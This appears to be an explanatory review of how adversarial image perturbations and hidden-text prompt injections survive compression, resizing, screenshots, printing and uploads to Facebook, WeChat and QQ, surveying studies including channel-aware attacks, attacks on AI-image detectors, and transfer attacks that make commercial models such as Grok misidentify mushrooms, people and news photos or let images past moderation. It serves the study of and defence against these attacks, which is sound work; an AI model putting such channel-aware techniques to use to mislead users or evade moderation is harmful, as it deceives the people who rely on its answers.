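# Which Delivery Channels an Adversarial Image Can Survive

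## What an adversarial image is and what happens to it on the way to a model

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered so that an AI model misreads it or acts on content that a person would not notice. Researchers first studied these images in classifiers, networks that sort photographs into fixed categories. The problem now also affects vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, and agents, which act on a computer or the web for a user and often work from screenshots.

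In many tests, the model receives the altered file directly. In practice, something usually happens to the image first: a social network compresses it, a browser shrinks it to fit a column, an agent captures it in a screenshot, or somebody prints it and a camera photographs the print. The delivery channel is everything that happens to the image between the attacker's file and the model's input. The payload is the part of the image that produces the effect. If the channel destroys the payload, the attack fails, even if it works perfectly on the original file.

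### Perturbations and readable text

A perturbation is a set of small pixel changes that can alter a model's output but mean nothing to a human viewer. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) shows a photograph that a classifier labelled "agama", a kind of lizard, with 99% confidence. The researchers then changed its pixels by one brightness level out of 255, far too little for a person to see, and the same classifier labelled it "rock crab" with 93% confidence. Their perturbation budget, meaning the largest change allowed to any pixel, was therefore 1/255.

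The other kind of payload is text in the picture that the model reads but a person overlooks, for instance because it is tiny or nearly the colour of its background. If the text contains instructions and the model follows them as if its user had given them, the attack is a prompt injection.

These payloads should fail differently. A perturbation depends on the exact values of thousands of pixels, so a processing step that no viewer would notice can destroy it. Text should last until it becomes hard to read, because letters are recognized by their shape. An "E" that has been blurred, compressed and shifted three pixels to the left is still an "E" as long as its strokes stand out from the background.

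That rule of thumb is less reliable for faint text, because letters only a few levels darker than their background are themselves a small pixel change. Text that a person can read may also be less legible to a model. OpenAI's developer documentation warns that its models may misread rotated text and advises enlarging small text.

### From the attacker's file to the model's input

In *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) summarise what outsiders have learned about Facebook's image processing by comparing uploaded pictures with downloaded ones. Facebook converts the format and forces every pixel value into the range 0 to 255. It shrinks the picture if it exceeds 2048 pixels, applies a filter to improve its appearance, and saves the result as a JPEG. Nobody outside the company knows exactly how the filter works or how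 Facebook chooses the JPEG quality, which varies from picture to picture. Adversarial perturbations often work poorly after passing through Facebook, as they do on the Chinese platforms WeChat and QQ.

A browser then downloads the saved copy and scales it to fit the page layout, so a photograph 2048 pixels wide may occupy 300 pixels on screen, and fewer on a phone. If an agent takes a screenshot, it captures the picture at that reduced size along with everything around it, and any detail that existed only in the full-size file is lost. The agent's software may compress the screenshot again before sending it to the model.

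The model's own preprocessing comes last. According to OpenAI, the "high" detail setting for GPT-6 Astra allows at most 2,500 patches of 32×32 pixels, so the service reduces a 2048×2048 image to 1600×1600. The "low" setting reduces the same image to 512×512, and "original" does not resize it. The application's developer chooses the setting, often without considering security, and that choice determines how much resizing a payload must survive.

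Anthropic gives a similar example for its Claude models. A scanned page of 1075×1520 pixels shrinks to 924×1307, and Claude then pads it along the bottom and right edges to 924×1316 so that both sides are multiples of 28.

Those multiples matter because many models first cut a picture into a grid of squares. Moving the picture relative to the grid can break a payload. *SteeringFrames* (2026) reports an effect on the open model Qwen2.5-VL that disappeared when the whole picture moved by two pixels, although no pixel value had changed.

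### What JPEG does to a block of pixels

Recompression means saving an image again in a lossy format, which discards fine detail to make the file smaller. The usual format is JPEG, which works in four steps and then packs the results losslessly.

1. The encoder converts each pixel from red, green and blue into one brightness value and two colour values. It usually stores the colour values at half resolution in each direction, because people see fine detail in brightness much better than in colour. Fine colour patterns therefore suffer before compression proper has started.
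2. It cuts the brightness and colour layers into blocks of 8×8 values.
3. A frequency transform, the discrete cosine transform, rewrites the 64 values of each block as 64 strengths. Each strength belongs to one fixed pattern, ranging from a uniform tone through gentle waves to something close to a fine checkerboard.
4. The encoder divides each strength by a rounding step and keeps only the nearest whole number. To display the picture, a decoder multiplies the whole numbers by the same steps and adds the patterns back together.

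In symbols, the strength of the pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v, each from 0 to 7, is

F(u,v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σ f(x,y) · cos((2x+1)uπ/16) · cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

where f(x,y) is the pixel value minus 128, the sum runs over all 64 pixels, and C is 1/√2 for frequency 0 and 1 otherwise. Apart from tiny arithmetic errors the transform loses nothing. The rounding does the damage, and it falls mostly on fine detail. In the example table that CCITT (1992), the standards body behind JPEG, printed for brightness, the step is 16 for the block's average and 99 for the finest pattern.

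Suppose a block has the value 168 in its left half and 88 in its right half, roughly like the edge of a letter. A faint checkerboard added to it makes pixels alternately 4 levels brighter and 4 levels darker. With the steps from the example table, the strongest components of the edge and the checkerboard come out as follows.

| Component | Strength | Rounding step | Strength ÷ step | Stored as | After decoding |
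|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter edge (slowest left-to-right wave) | 290 | 11 | 26.4 | 26 | 286 |
| Checkerboard (finest pattern) | 26.3 | 99 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

The edge is almost intact after decoding, but the checkerboard is gone because its weaker components also round to zero, and no decoder can recover it from a stored zero.

But the outcome depends on the quality setting. Halving all the steps, which CCITT notes usually gives a picture nearly indistinguishable from the source, reduces the finest pattern's step to 49.5. The pattern's strength of 26.3 divided by 49.5 is 0.53, which rounds up to 1, so the decoder restores the pattern at 49.5, nearly twice its original strength. At these smaller steps, a checkerboard of one level would still vanish, but one of five levels would survive.

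Dziugaite and colleagues found much the same threshold for real perturbations, which are less regular than a checkerboard. They perturbed every image in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and saved the results as JPEGs at quality 75. On clean images, the classifier gave its preferred label an average probability of about 0.6. A perturbation of 1/255 lowered that label's average probability to below 0.15, and compression raised it back to just over 0.4. At 5/255 and 10/255, compression hardly helped.

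As a control, they also shuffled JPEG's pixel changes to random positions and added them to the perturbed images. The images stayed adversarial, so the recovery depended on the particular changes JPEG makes, not just their size. They could not explain why in 2016. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) traced the recovery mainly to the suppression of high-frequency content, which is also what happened to the checkerboard.

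### What resizing does

Software can shrink an image by averaging pixels or by sampling them. Averaging blends neighbouring pixels, so two with values of 104 and 96 become one of 100, and a pattern that alternated between those values disappears. Sampling keeps some pixels and discards the rest. Keeping every second pixel in the row 104, 96, 104, 96 leaves 104, 104, which turns the pattern into a slight brightening that affects the model differently or not at all. Sampling can also reveal text that was invisible at full size.

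Enlarging an image also creates new pixels. The CCITT (1992) rule for doubling an image places a new pixel between each pair of neighbours and sets it to their average. Most resizing uses a less simple ratio. When Claude's preprocessing shrinks a page from 1075 pixels wide to 924, each new pixel spans about 1.16 old ones, so nearly every value in the result is a blend of old values.

Letters survive moderate shrinking better. A letter 20 pixels tall is still easy to read at half size, but after two more halvings it is only 2.5 pixels tall, which is too small to show its strokes.

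### Paper, light, lens and sensor

A picture can also reach a model through the physical world, on a poster, a label or a road sign. The printer reproduces it with dots of a few inks and cannot match every colour a screen can show. The light on the paper is uneven, tints it, and may leave shadow or glare. The lens adds some blur, and the camera's position determines the perspective and how many pixels the print fills. Each point on the sensor usually records only one of the three primary colours, with some random noise, and the camera's software estimates the other two. A phone then typically sharpens the photograph and saves it in a lossy format, which starts the digital channel described above again.

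The main difference between the printed and digital routes is that the digital one is repeatable. Facebook's processing may be secret, but an attacker can upload a test picture and see the result, whereas two photographs of the same poster are never identical. Perturbations can still survive being printed and photographed. Dziugaite and colleagues describe an early experiment in which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed perturbed images and photographed them with a phone. A large fraction still fooled the classifier.

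### Three ways an agent receives an image

Agents differ in which of these steps they put between the picture and the model.

Some systems fetch the image file directly. Anthropic's *Vision* guide says developers can supply a picture as data embedded in the request, as a web address, or as a reference to an uploaded file. OpenAI offers the same choices. The payload then skips page rendering and the screenshot, and if the attacker hosts the file on a server that leaves it untouched, only the model's own preprocessing can alter it.

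Other models see a rendered screenshot. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for web agents. The software takes a screenshot and lists the elements the agent could click, each with a label such as a number. The model answers in free text, the software extracts the chosen label, and the browser clicks the matching element. The attacker's image is one small region of the screenshot, and its position, label and neighboring products may change the next time the page loads.

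Still other agents read only the text in a page's underlying code, where a picture may appear as alt text, the description a page's author writes for people who cannot see the image. Changes to the image's pixels cannot reach a model by that route. An attacker who controls the alt text can write instructions there, but that attack doesn't depend on the image. Some systems instead have a separate model caption the image. The payload then has to fool the captioning model, and only what ends up in the caption is passed on.

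### Reading a survival figure

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker intended, under the test's definition. Survival is the fraction of that rate that remains after the image has passed through a channel. If an attack works in 80% of attempts on the original file and in 20% after a screenshot, survival is 25%.

How well an attack survives a channel depends heavily on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. *MissClick* (2026) tested both on models that look at a screenshot and return the coordinates to click. On one of them, OS-Atlas, JPEG compression cut untargeted success from about 75% to below 21%, and targeted success fell below 5%.

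Even the remaining untargeted errors may overstate the attack's effect. The same compression lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy on clean screenshots from 84.2% to 79.3%, so compression could have caused some of the wrong clicks without the attack. *MissClick* also prepared its images without accounting for compression, so its results do not apply to a channel-aware attack, which is prepared with the expected processing in mind.

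An attack's success also depends on the attacker's access to the target model. With white-box access, the attacker can inspect the model's internal parameters. In the black-box setting, as Liu and colleagues define it, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. An attacker without access can prepare the image on another model and hope for transfer, meaning that the image also works against the target. Researchers have seen transfer between classifiers with different designs and different training data. But transfer attacks often start from a lower success rate, which the survival figure doesn't show. If a white-box attack falls from 90% success to 45%, it is still a serious problem, while a transfer attack that falls from 10% to 5% has the same 50% survival.

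Results also depend on which attempts the test counted. *FAIRP* (2026) studied images planted in a collection that a model searches for material to answer questions. It took 100 attacks that had already succeeded and processed the images. After JPEG compression, 93 still worked, and after the images were shrunk to 90% of their size and enlarged again, 74 did. These survival rates don't measure how often the attack works before processing. If that original rate were 50%, a survival rate of 93% would leave about 46%.

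The choice of measure can change the answer just as much. *PrivMark* (2026) studies perturbations that people add to their own photographs so that a vision-language model will not reveal private details. It tested the same images on LLaVA-1.5, an open model, using both a suppression score and a refusal rate. After mild JPEG compression, the suppression score kept 84% of its value, but the refusal rate kept only 62%. After strong compression, they kept 49% and 33%. The model also refused 2.8% of the time with no perturbation, and subtracting that baseline lowers the 33% to 30%.

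For agents, the strictest measure is what the browser does. Han and colleagues tested two earlier image attacks, designed around the model's output or an intermediate caption, and counted only clicks the agent executed. Neither attack had an average success rate above 17.4%.

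## Facebook, WeChat and QQ: perturbed images before and after upload

In 2023, Liu and colleagues uploaded perturbed images to Facebook, WeChat and QQ, downloaded the platforms' copies, and counted how many still fooled a classifier. Most studies of this channel only simulate a platform, so theirs is still the main direct measurement. But its main targets were VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, image classifiers from 2014 and 2015 that can't read text or follow instructions. The test is good evidence of what an upload does to a perturbation, but we can infer little from it about how current vision-language models would respond to what remains.

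### How the test worked

The conditions favoured the attacker, because the researchers had white-box access and counted any wrong label as a success. They perturbed only pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, and recorded the attack success rate before and after upload. Most pictures came from ImageNet. A smaller test used Cifar-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories.

The platforms limit uploads, so the tests used only 200 images on Facebook, 100 on WeChat and 50 on QQ. Each image on QQ accounts for two percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about ±14 points for a result of 60% on QQ and about ±7 points for a result of 45% on Facebook.

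The published tables also omit results for unaltered images sent through the same platforms, so readers can't subtract the errors that compression alone causes. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, found that strong JPEG compression alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.1% to 66.3%. They used quality 25, which is harsher than any of the three platforms, but the lowest success rates after upload may still include some errors from compression alone.

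### What the platforms did to the pictures

Facebook's processing ends with JPEG compression. A JPEG file stores the table of rounding steps used to compress it, and lower quality settings use larger steps, so anyone can work out the setting from a downloaded copy. Liu and colleagues did this with perturbed images 256 pixels on a side, far below the 2048-pixel limit for resizing. Facebook saved most of them at quality 92. The typical setting was 85 on QQ and 58 on WeChat.

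Under the common convention for turning a quality number into rounding steps, the checkerboard from the previous section must be at least 2 brightness levels strong to survive at quality 92, 3 at 85, and 7 at 58. Real perturbations spread some of their strength over coarser patterns, which survive more easily. At quality 92 the rounding step for the slowest wave is only about 2, so even a perturbation of one level can partly survive Facebook.

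### Ordinary attacks after Facebook

The researchers tested several established methods of perturbing images. One searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. A cruder one calculates the change in a single step, and an iterative one refines it over many rounds. The single-step and iterative methods had a perturbation budget of 1/255 in the ImageNet tests on Facebook. The table gives success rates before and after upload, first for ordinary attacks and then for channel-aware versions.

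| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change, ordinary | 100% → 12% | 100% → 19% | 100% → 26.5% |
| Smallest change, channel-aware | 100% → 70% | 100% → 70.5% | 100% → 88% |
| Iterative, ordinary | 98% → 45% | 94% → 43.5% | 85.5% → 53% |
| Iterative, channel-aware | 99% → 93% | 86.5% → 88.5% | 80% → 81.5% |
| Single-step, ordinary | 98.5% → 81.5% | 87.5% → 66.5% | 81.5% → 68.5% |
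| Single-step, channel-aware | 98.5% → 90.5% | 86.5% → 76% | 79.5% → 77% |

The attack that changes the image least appears strongest before upload, but after upload to Facebook it is the weakest of the ordinary attacks, and the crudest is the strongest. Ranking these attacks by their success before upload therefore gives the reverse of their order on Facebook.

The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the smallest-change attack has no fixed limit per pixel. The researchers matched its ordinary and channel-aware versions by total change, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. This averaged about 0.6 on VGG-19. A single-step attack that moved every colour value of a 224×224 picture by one level would have a total change of about 1.5, so the attack that collapsed had altered the picture less than half as much.

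### Distance from the decision boundary

Liu and colleagues suggest that the smallest-change attack fails because its images lie very close to the classifier's decision boundary, the line between one label and another. A small disturbance can push them back to the correct side.

The classification margin puts a number on this. Evans and colleagues define it as

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_k(x), for k ≠ y

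where f_y(x) is the classifier's score for the correct label and the second term is its highest score for any other. The picture gets the right label when the margin is positive. Suppose that an untouched picture has a margin of 4. An attack that looks for the smallest change might stop at −0.1, because that is already a wrong answer. If the upload raises the margin by 1, the result is 0.9 and the label is correct again. Another attack that had pushed the margin down to −3 would end at −2 and still succeed.

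Success after upload rose with the size of the perturbation, which fits the idea that larger changes carry images further past the boundary. In one test on VGG-19, Facebook had also altered the surviving images less than those that failed, with a mean squared pixel change of about 22 against 30. On ResNet-50, however, the two groups were almost identical, at 22.5 and 22.7.

The researchers also report that surviving images fooled the classifier with fairly high confidence. On Inception-V3, the strongest wrong label had an average probability of 80%. But they measured this after upload, when surviving images are by definition still misclassified, so it is weak evidence of how far past the decision boundary the images were before upload.

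The iterative attack lost much more than the single-step one under the same budget, plausibly because many rounds of refinement fit the perturbation to the classifier's response to exact pixel values, and processing spoils that fit. The Facebook test was not designed to check this explanation. Distance from the boundary doesn't easily explain the difference, since refinement normally pushes an image further into the wrong label and so ought to help.

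Evans and colleagues offer a related explanation, that compression removes some of the components that carried the perturbed pictures across the decision boundary. In their simulated test on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 categories, a single-step attack cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.3% to 23.4%. Compressing the perturbed pictures raised accuracy to 45.9%, recovering about 40% of the loss.

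They also tested the reverse order, in which the attacker perturbs an already compressed picture. They argue that compression makes the later attack easier because it brings the decision boundary closer to a clean picture. The paper illustrates this with accuracies of 23.4% for the ordinary attack and 8.5% for the attack on compressed pictures, but those figures don't appear to share a perturbation budget. At equal budgets, the effect in this test is modest. Compressing first lowers accuracy from 42.1% to 38.2% at the lowest budget, and from 10.0% to 8.5% at the budget that produced the 8.5% figure.

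### Images prepared for Facebook

Liu and colleagues made the channel-aware versions using a model of the platform's processing. After upload to Facebook, the iterative attack on VGG-19 succeeded in 93% of cases with these images, compared with 45% for the ordinary ones, at the same budget of 1/255. The success rate of the smallest-change attack rose from 12% to 70%, with nearly the same total change. Facebook's processing was therefore predictable enough for an attacker to plan around.

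This preparation only slightly reduced the attacks' success before upload. The largest drop in the table is on ResNet-50, where the iterative attack's success rate fell from 94% to 86.5%. Two older methods tested for comparison reduced success before upload much more. With one of them, which prepares images for JPEG compression alone, the smallest-change attack on VGG-19 worked in 14.5% of cases before upload and 65% afterwards.

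Many of those images therefore fooled the classifier only after Facebook had processed them. A defender who checks the files before that processing would miss them, so it makes more sense to check the copy that the model will receive.

Processing the images again after they had passed through Facebook still weakened the attacks. Recompressing them at quality 75 before giving them to ResNet-50 reduced the success rate from 88.5% to 39.5% for the channel-aware iterative attack and from 70.5% to 21.5% for the channel-aware smallest-change attack. Randomly resizing and padding the images reduced the iterative attack's success rate to 41.5%. The attacker had not planned for either step, so both would probably work less well against an attacker who knew about them.

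### The same images on WeChat and QQ

An attacker can also prepare an image for the wrong platform. The main results for the three platforms are not directly comparable, because the single-step and iterative attacks had a budget of 1/255 on Facebook, 2/255 on QQ and 3/255 on WeChat. A separate test avoided this problem by sending images prepared for Facebook through all three platforms, with VGG-19 as the target. The budget was 1/255 for the single-step and iterative attacks, and the total change was about 0.6 for the smallest-change attack.

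| Success after upload | Facebook | WeChat | QQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, ordinary | 45% | 19.5% | 21% |
| Iterative, prepared for Facebook | 93% | 25% | 26% |
| Single-step, ordinary | 81.5% | 31% | 36% |
| Single-step, prepared for Facebook | 90.5% | 43% | 46.5% |
| Smallest change, ordinary | 12% | 16.5% | 12% |
| Smallest change, prepared for Facebook | 70% | 37.5% | 46.5% |

Preparing the iterative attack for Facebook added 48 points there, but only 5.5 on WeChat and 5 on QQ. A result such as 46.5% can't come from 50 images, so this test must have used more images on QQ than the main test did. If it used 200, as on Facebook, a five-point gap is ten images and could easily be chance.

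The smallest-change attack kept more of its gain, 21 points on WeChat and 34.5 on QQ. Liu and colleagues infer from results like this that preparation for one platform partly carries over to others. That seems right for this attack, but no method they tried reached 50% success on the unfamiliar platforms.

Adversarial images often survive upload to WeChat and QQ when the attack is prepared for those platforms. When the researchers prepared the iterative attack for WeChat, 64% of the images worked after upload, compared with 20% for the ordinary version at the same budget of 3/255. On QQ, at 2/255, the figures were 60% and 8%. In the cross-platform test, the two platforms were protected mostly because the attacker had prepared for a different one.

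These numbers are also rough. The 8% is four images out of 50, and the same ordinary attack reached 21% on QQ in the cross-platform test with half the perturbation budget. A larger perturbation should not normally do worse, so much of the difference probably comes from which images were in each set.

A mismatch offers less protection if the attacker can predict the route. The researchers think attackers often can, either from the routes a user's pictures have taken before or from an organisation's rule that staff send files through one app.

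### When the JPEG quality is wrong

Mismatch can also occur within a single format. In *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025) write that JPEG severely limits where attacks can be used, because almost every web application relies on it. They compared an ordinary attack, an attack prepared for one fixed JPEG quality, and a version that adapts to the quality in use, all with white-box access.

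The fixed version worked in 66.4% of cases at quality 80, but in only 13.1% at quality 70 and 11.5% at quality 90. The result at quality 90 is surprising, because that setting discards less detail and the ordinary attack worked in 22.1% of cases there. Preparing an attack for a particular compression setting can apparently make it less effective under gentler compression than not preparing it at all.

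The adaptive version stayed between 64% and 66% at all three quality levels. But its average distortion was 0.121, compared with 0.068 for the fixed version, so a larger perturbation may explain some of its steadiness. In separate comparisons at equal perturbation, the adaptive attack still outperformed earlier compression-resistant methods.

Facebook varies its JPEG quality from picture to picture. This should hinder an attack tuned to a single setting, but it is less of an obstacle to one that can adapt. Liu and colleagues reached 93% on Facebook despite the variation.

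### When compression also weakens the model

Recompression changes the image content the model relies on as well as the perturbation, and sometimes the effect on the content is larger. For example, many detectors of AI-generated images depend on faint traces that compression also removes.

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, studied detectors that pass a picture through part of an image generator and measure how closely the output matches the original. A close match suggests that the generator made the picture. The researchers perturbed 300 synthetic images to make them look real to these detectors and compared them with 100 real photographs. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random synthetic image as more suspicious than a random real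 one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Perturbation budgets of 3/255 or 4/255 were generally enough to lower the AUROC to 50%.

In simulations of JPEG compression at various strengths, quality 90 slightly improved the detectors' performance on the perturbed images because it damaged the perturbations more than the traces the detectors rely on. As compression grew heavier, it hurt the detectors more than it helped them, so a platform that compresses more heavily is not necessarily safer for this kind of model, even if it erases more of the perturbation.

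Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, found a similar tension with four detectors that are trained classifiers. They prepared most of their images on other models, with a budget of 8/255, and relied on the perturbations transferring to the detectors. Their "medium" simulation of a social network shrank each picture to 75% of its size and saved it at quality 50. The "high" simulation shrank the picture further, saved it at quality 20, and added blur and noise.

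With no attack, the detectors' average AUROC fell from 87.5% on untouched files to 80.1% after simulated medium processing and 66.6% after high. Medium processing made the weaker attacks much less effective. With one that applied the same perturbation to every image, AUROC was 7.6% before processing and 41% after. Under the strongest attack, medium processing raised AUROC only from 0.0% to 1.5%. High processing raised it to 28.2%, so the detectors still ranked most pairs in the wrong order. The researchers think this attack remained effective because its preparation already allowed for resizing.

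A budget of 8/255 is eight times the limit in the main Facebook test, so these results are consistent with the ordinary attacks largely failing there. They suggest that a defender shouldn't rely on one moderate round of compression to stop larger perturbations.

### Few newer tests use live platforms

Mavali and colleagues write that testing on a real platform would be ideal, but they simulated the platforms because real tests can breach the terms of service and because nobody can reproduce the results once the company changes its compression.

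Studies now usually simulate the upload. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) used JPEG compression in place of an upload. It tested attacks that made a classifier label cats as dogs without access to the classifier's parameters. Two of the attacks produced very few images that still worked after compression, but with a third, the classifier's confidence in the wrong label fell only slightly for the vast majority of images. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) simulated resizing, compression and screenshots, and confined the perturbation to bands like those that hold the text of a meme. Detectors with an AUROC of about 99% on clean files still did substantially worse on these images.

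In *Three-in-One*, Lv, Tang and colleagues (2024) ran one of the few later tests on real platforms. To protect privacy, they perturbed photographs of faces so that a search system would fail to find other pictures of the same person. They then uploaded the photographs by hand to Facebook, WeChat and Weibo and downloaded them again. The work was slow, and they note that a platform may treat heavy uploading and downloading as abnormal behaviour.

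Their method improved on earlier ones by up to about 33% in simulated processing, but by at most 10% on the live platforms. These are best cases from different tests, so their ratio means little, but the gap is still a reason to be careful with gains measured in simulation. The perturbation budget was 16/255, which also makes the results hard to compare with those from 2023.

Facebook may have changed how it processes uploads. Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025), in *TrueFake*, shared 60,000 ordinary and AI-generated images, none of them adversarial, on each of three networks, including Facebook. Facebook saved them at qualities from 61 to 92, depending on the image, and shrank any image wider than 720 pixels to that width. In May 2026, *Stego Battlefield*, a study of data hidden in images, reported that Facebook saved images at a quality of about 90 and that the upload destroyed the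 hidden data.

The 720-pixel limit is far below the 2048 pixels that Liu and colleagues describe. Dell'Anna and colleagues uploaded through Facebook's programming interface, so the difference could come from the upload route as much as from a change of policy. They also note, however, that platforms often update their processing. Shrinking a picture from 2048 pixels wide to 720 replaces about every eight pixels with one, and at quality 61 the checkerboard would need a strength of 6 levels instead of 2 to survive.

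## Perturbed images on X and in commercial models

A vision-language model that misreads a perturbed picture can give a confident explanation, where a classifier would give only a wrong label, to a reader who assumes that the model sees what they see. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested how far an attacker can exploit this in commercial models.

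One target was Grok, xAI's assistant, which people on the social network X can ask about a post. In one example, a post recommends foraged mushrooms for soup and shows a photograph of death caps, which are deadly. People still see death caps in the photograph, but the perturbation makes Grok identify them as edible oyster mushrooms. Grok therefore confirms the recommendation when another user asks about it.

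The researchers could not inspect the commercial models, so they prepared the images on openly available ones and relied on transfer. They used techniques that had been public for about a decade because they wanted to establish the least an attacker could do. The perturbation budget was 8/255 in most tests.

### Misrecognition and hidden instructions

This attack changes what the model perceives but not how it behaves. Grok gave a helpful and honest answer to the mushroom question, but it had misidentified the mushroom. By contrast, a prompt injection has to make the model follow the attacker's instructions, and a jailbreak has to make it break its own safety rules. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training a model to refuse harmful requests does not protect against misrecognition, since nothing indicates to the model that it is doing anything wrong.

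Misrecognition is also more limited, because the attacker can only obtain answers that the model would honestly give if it were looking at some other picture. One test paired a headline about a billionaire's death with a perturbation that made Grok see Elon Musk. Grok rejected the claim because it found no other reports that somebody so famous had died, and no choice of picture would have changed that.

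The researchers argue that misrecognition transfers between models more reliably than image-based jailbreaks and prompt injections because models with different designs represent an image's basic visual content in similar ways. A perturbation that makes one model misidentify an image as an oyster mushroom therefore has a good chance of doing the same to another.

There is decent evidence that the other kind of attack transfers badly. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) covered more than 40 vision-language models, and its researchers struggled to find an image that would jailbreak models other than the ones they had prepared it on. They had partial success between models that started from identical parameters and differed only in some later training. They suspect that transfer depends heavily on how a model passes the output of its vision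 component to its language component.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes an experiment that may explain this. The researchers attacked image classifiers by changing either the picture or the signals inside the network. Changes to the picture often transferred to other classifiers, but changes to the internal signals hardly transferred at all. The language component of a vision-language model receives internal signals from the vision component, in a form particular to that model, rather than the pixels themselves. A perturbation meant to steer the language component has to work through those signals, so its failure to transfer would fit that result.

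All this concerns instructions carried by a perturbation. Readable text doesn't have the same difficulty, because any model that can read can receive it.

### Eight photographs and ninety pairings

In their first measured test, Zhang and colleagues used eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. They perturbed each photograph so that a model would associate it with fake news, then asked six models, five times per photograph, whether it was authentic. An attempt succeeded if the model called the event fake.

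The second test used photographs of ten public figures. The researchers made nine perturbed copies of each person's photograph, one towards each of the other nine people, for a total of 90 images. They asked four models who was in each image and counted targeted success (the model named the intended wrong person) and untargeted success (it did not name the right person).

| Model | Historical photographs called fake | Identity, targeted | Identity, untargeted |
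|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | refuses to identify people | refuses to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | refuses to identify people | refuses to identify people |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |

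The historical figures are the weaker evidence, since each comes from 40 answers about only eight pictures. The researchers write that every model except Claude Opus 4.6 was fooled in most cases, but Qwen was fooled in 19 of 40 answers (47.5%), just under half.

A bigger problem is that the pictures really had been altered. ChatGPT called the photograph of the real moon landing fake because the image looked altered or synthetic. In a separate test with a portrait, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT could all identify the perturbed copy by its visible noise when asked which one had been manipulated. Some of the successes could therefore come from models that detected the alteration and drew the wrong conclusion from it. The paper doesn't report results for the untouched photographs or for copies with random noise of the same strength, which would help separate this effect from the intended effect of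 the perturbation.

The identity test is more convincing, at least for targeted success, because random damage might stop a model from recognising Taylor Swift but would rarely make it name one particular other celebrity. Grok 4.2 named the intended person in 49 of 90 cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 20. Results also varied with the gender and ethnicity of the people paired, but the researchers treat these differences as preliminary because each group had only two to six people.

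They also found that perturbations often led moderation systems to accept images and requests that they had refused without them.

Later work in 2026 found the same weakness. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows perturbed images that made commercial models describe content the attacker had chosen, and reports that its method outperforms earlier transfer attacks. (An MLLM is a multimodal large language model, here much the same as a vision-language model.) *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports a best result of 93% in tests on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without using the target model to prepare the images.

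Such success rates depend heavily on how closely a model's free description must match the attacker's target image to count as a success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes results under a strict similarity threshold, where the paper's own method succeeded in only 3.3% to 15.0% of cases on commercial models, and an earlier method in as few as 0.3%. A description can miss that threshold and still mislead a user, so the strict figures probably understate the danger as much as figures from a loose threshold overstate it.

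The ranking of models also changes between tests. Claude Opus 4.6 was harder to fool than GPT 5.4 with the eight historical photographs, but under the strict threshold the attack succeeded on it 12.1% of the time, compared with 3.8% for GPT 5.4. A buyer who wanted the more robust of the two would learn little from either test alone.

### Budget, visible noise and text in the picture

The identity attack needs a fairly large perturbation. Targeted success was close to zero on all four models at a budget of 4/255 and ranged from 56% to 78% at 16/255. The threshold depends on the task, since the smaller budget was enough to make most models respond unfavorably to one product photograph. But Zhang and colleagues think strong transfer inherently requires larger patterns.

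Larger patterns are easier to see. Even at 4/255 or 8/255, the perturbations can leave visible features that an attentive user might notice, especially in high-resolution pictures, though the amount varies from image to image. The researchers reply that an attacker spreading a rumour doesn't need to fool everyone. That is fair, but visible features make the attack less suitable for deceiving one careful person.

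A model's answer can also expose the attack by describing details that aren't in the picture. When Grok recommended a worn-out pair of shoes over a new one, it praised their "Air Jordan styling", although the shoes in the picture were unbranded.

Prominent text in the picture was the strongest obstacle. The researchers tried to make models misidentify the subject of a news article from a screenshot. Perturbing only the photograph failed on every model, apparently because the models read the words around it. Perturbing the whole screenshot, including the text, worked much better. With an article about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, five of six models named Elon Musk in every attempt, even though the text gave Ahn's name. With another article, the attack worked on only two of the six, and two others declined to identify anyone. The attack also failed when the user asked what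 the article said about the person, because the model then relied on the text.

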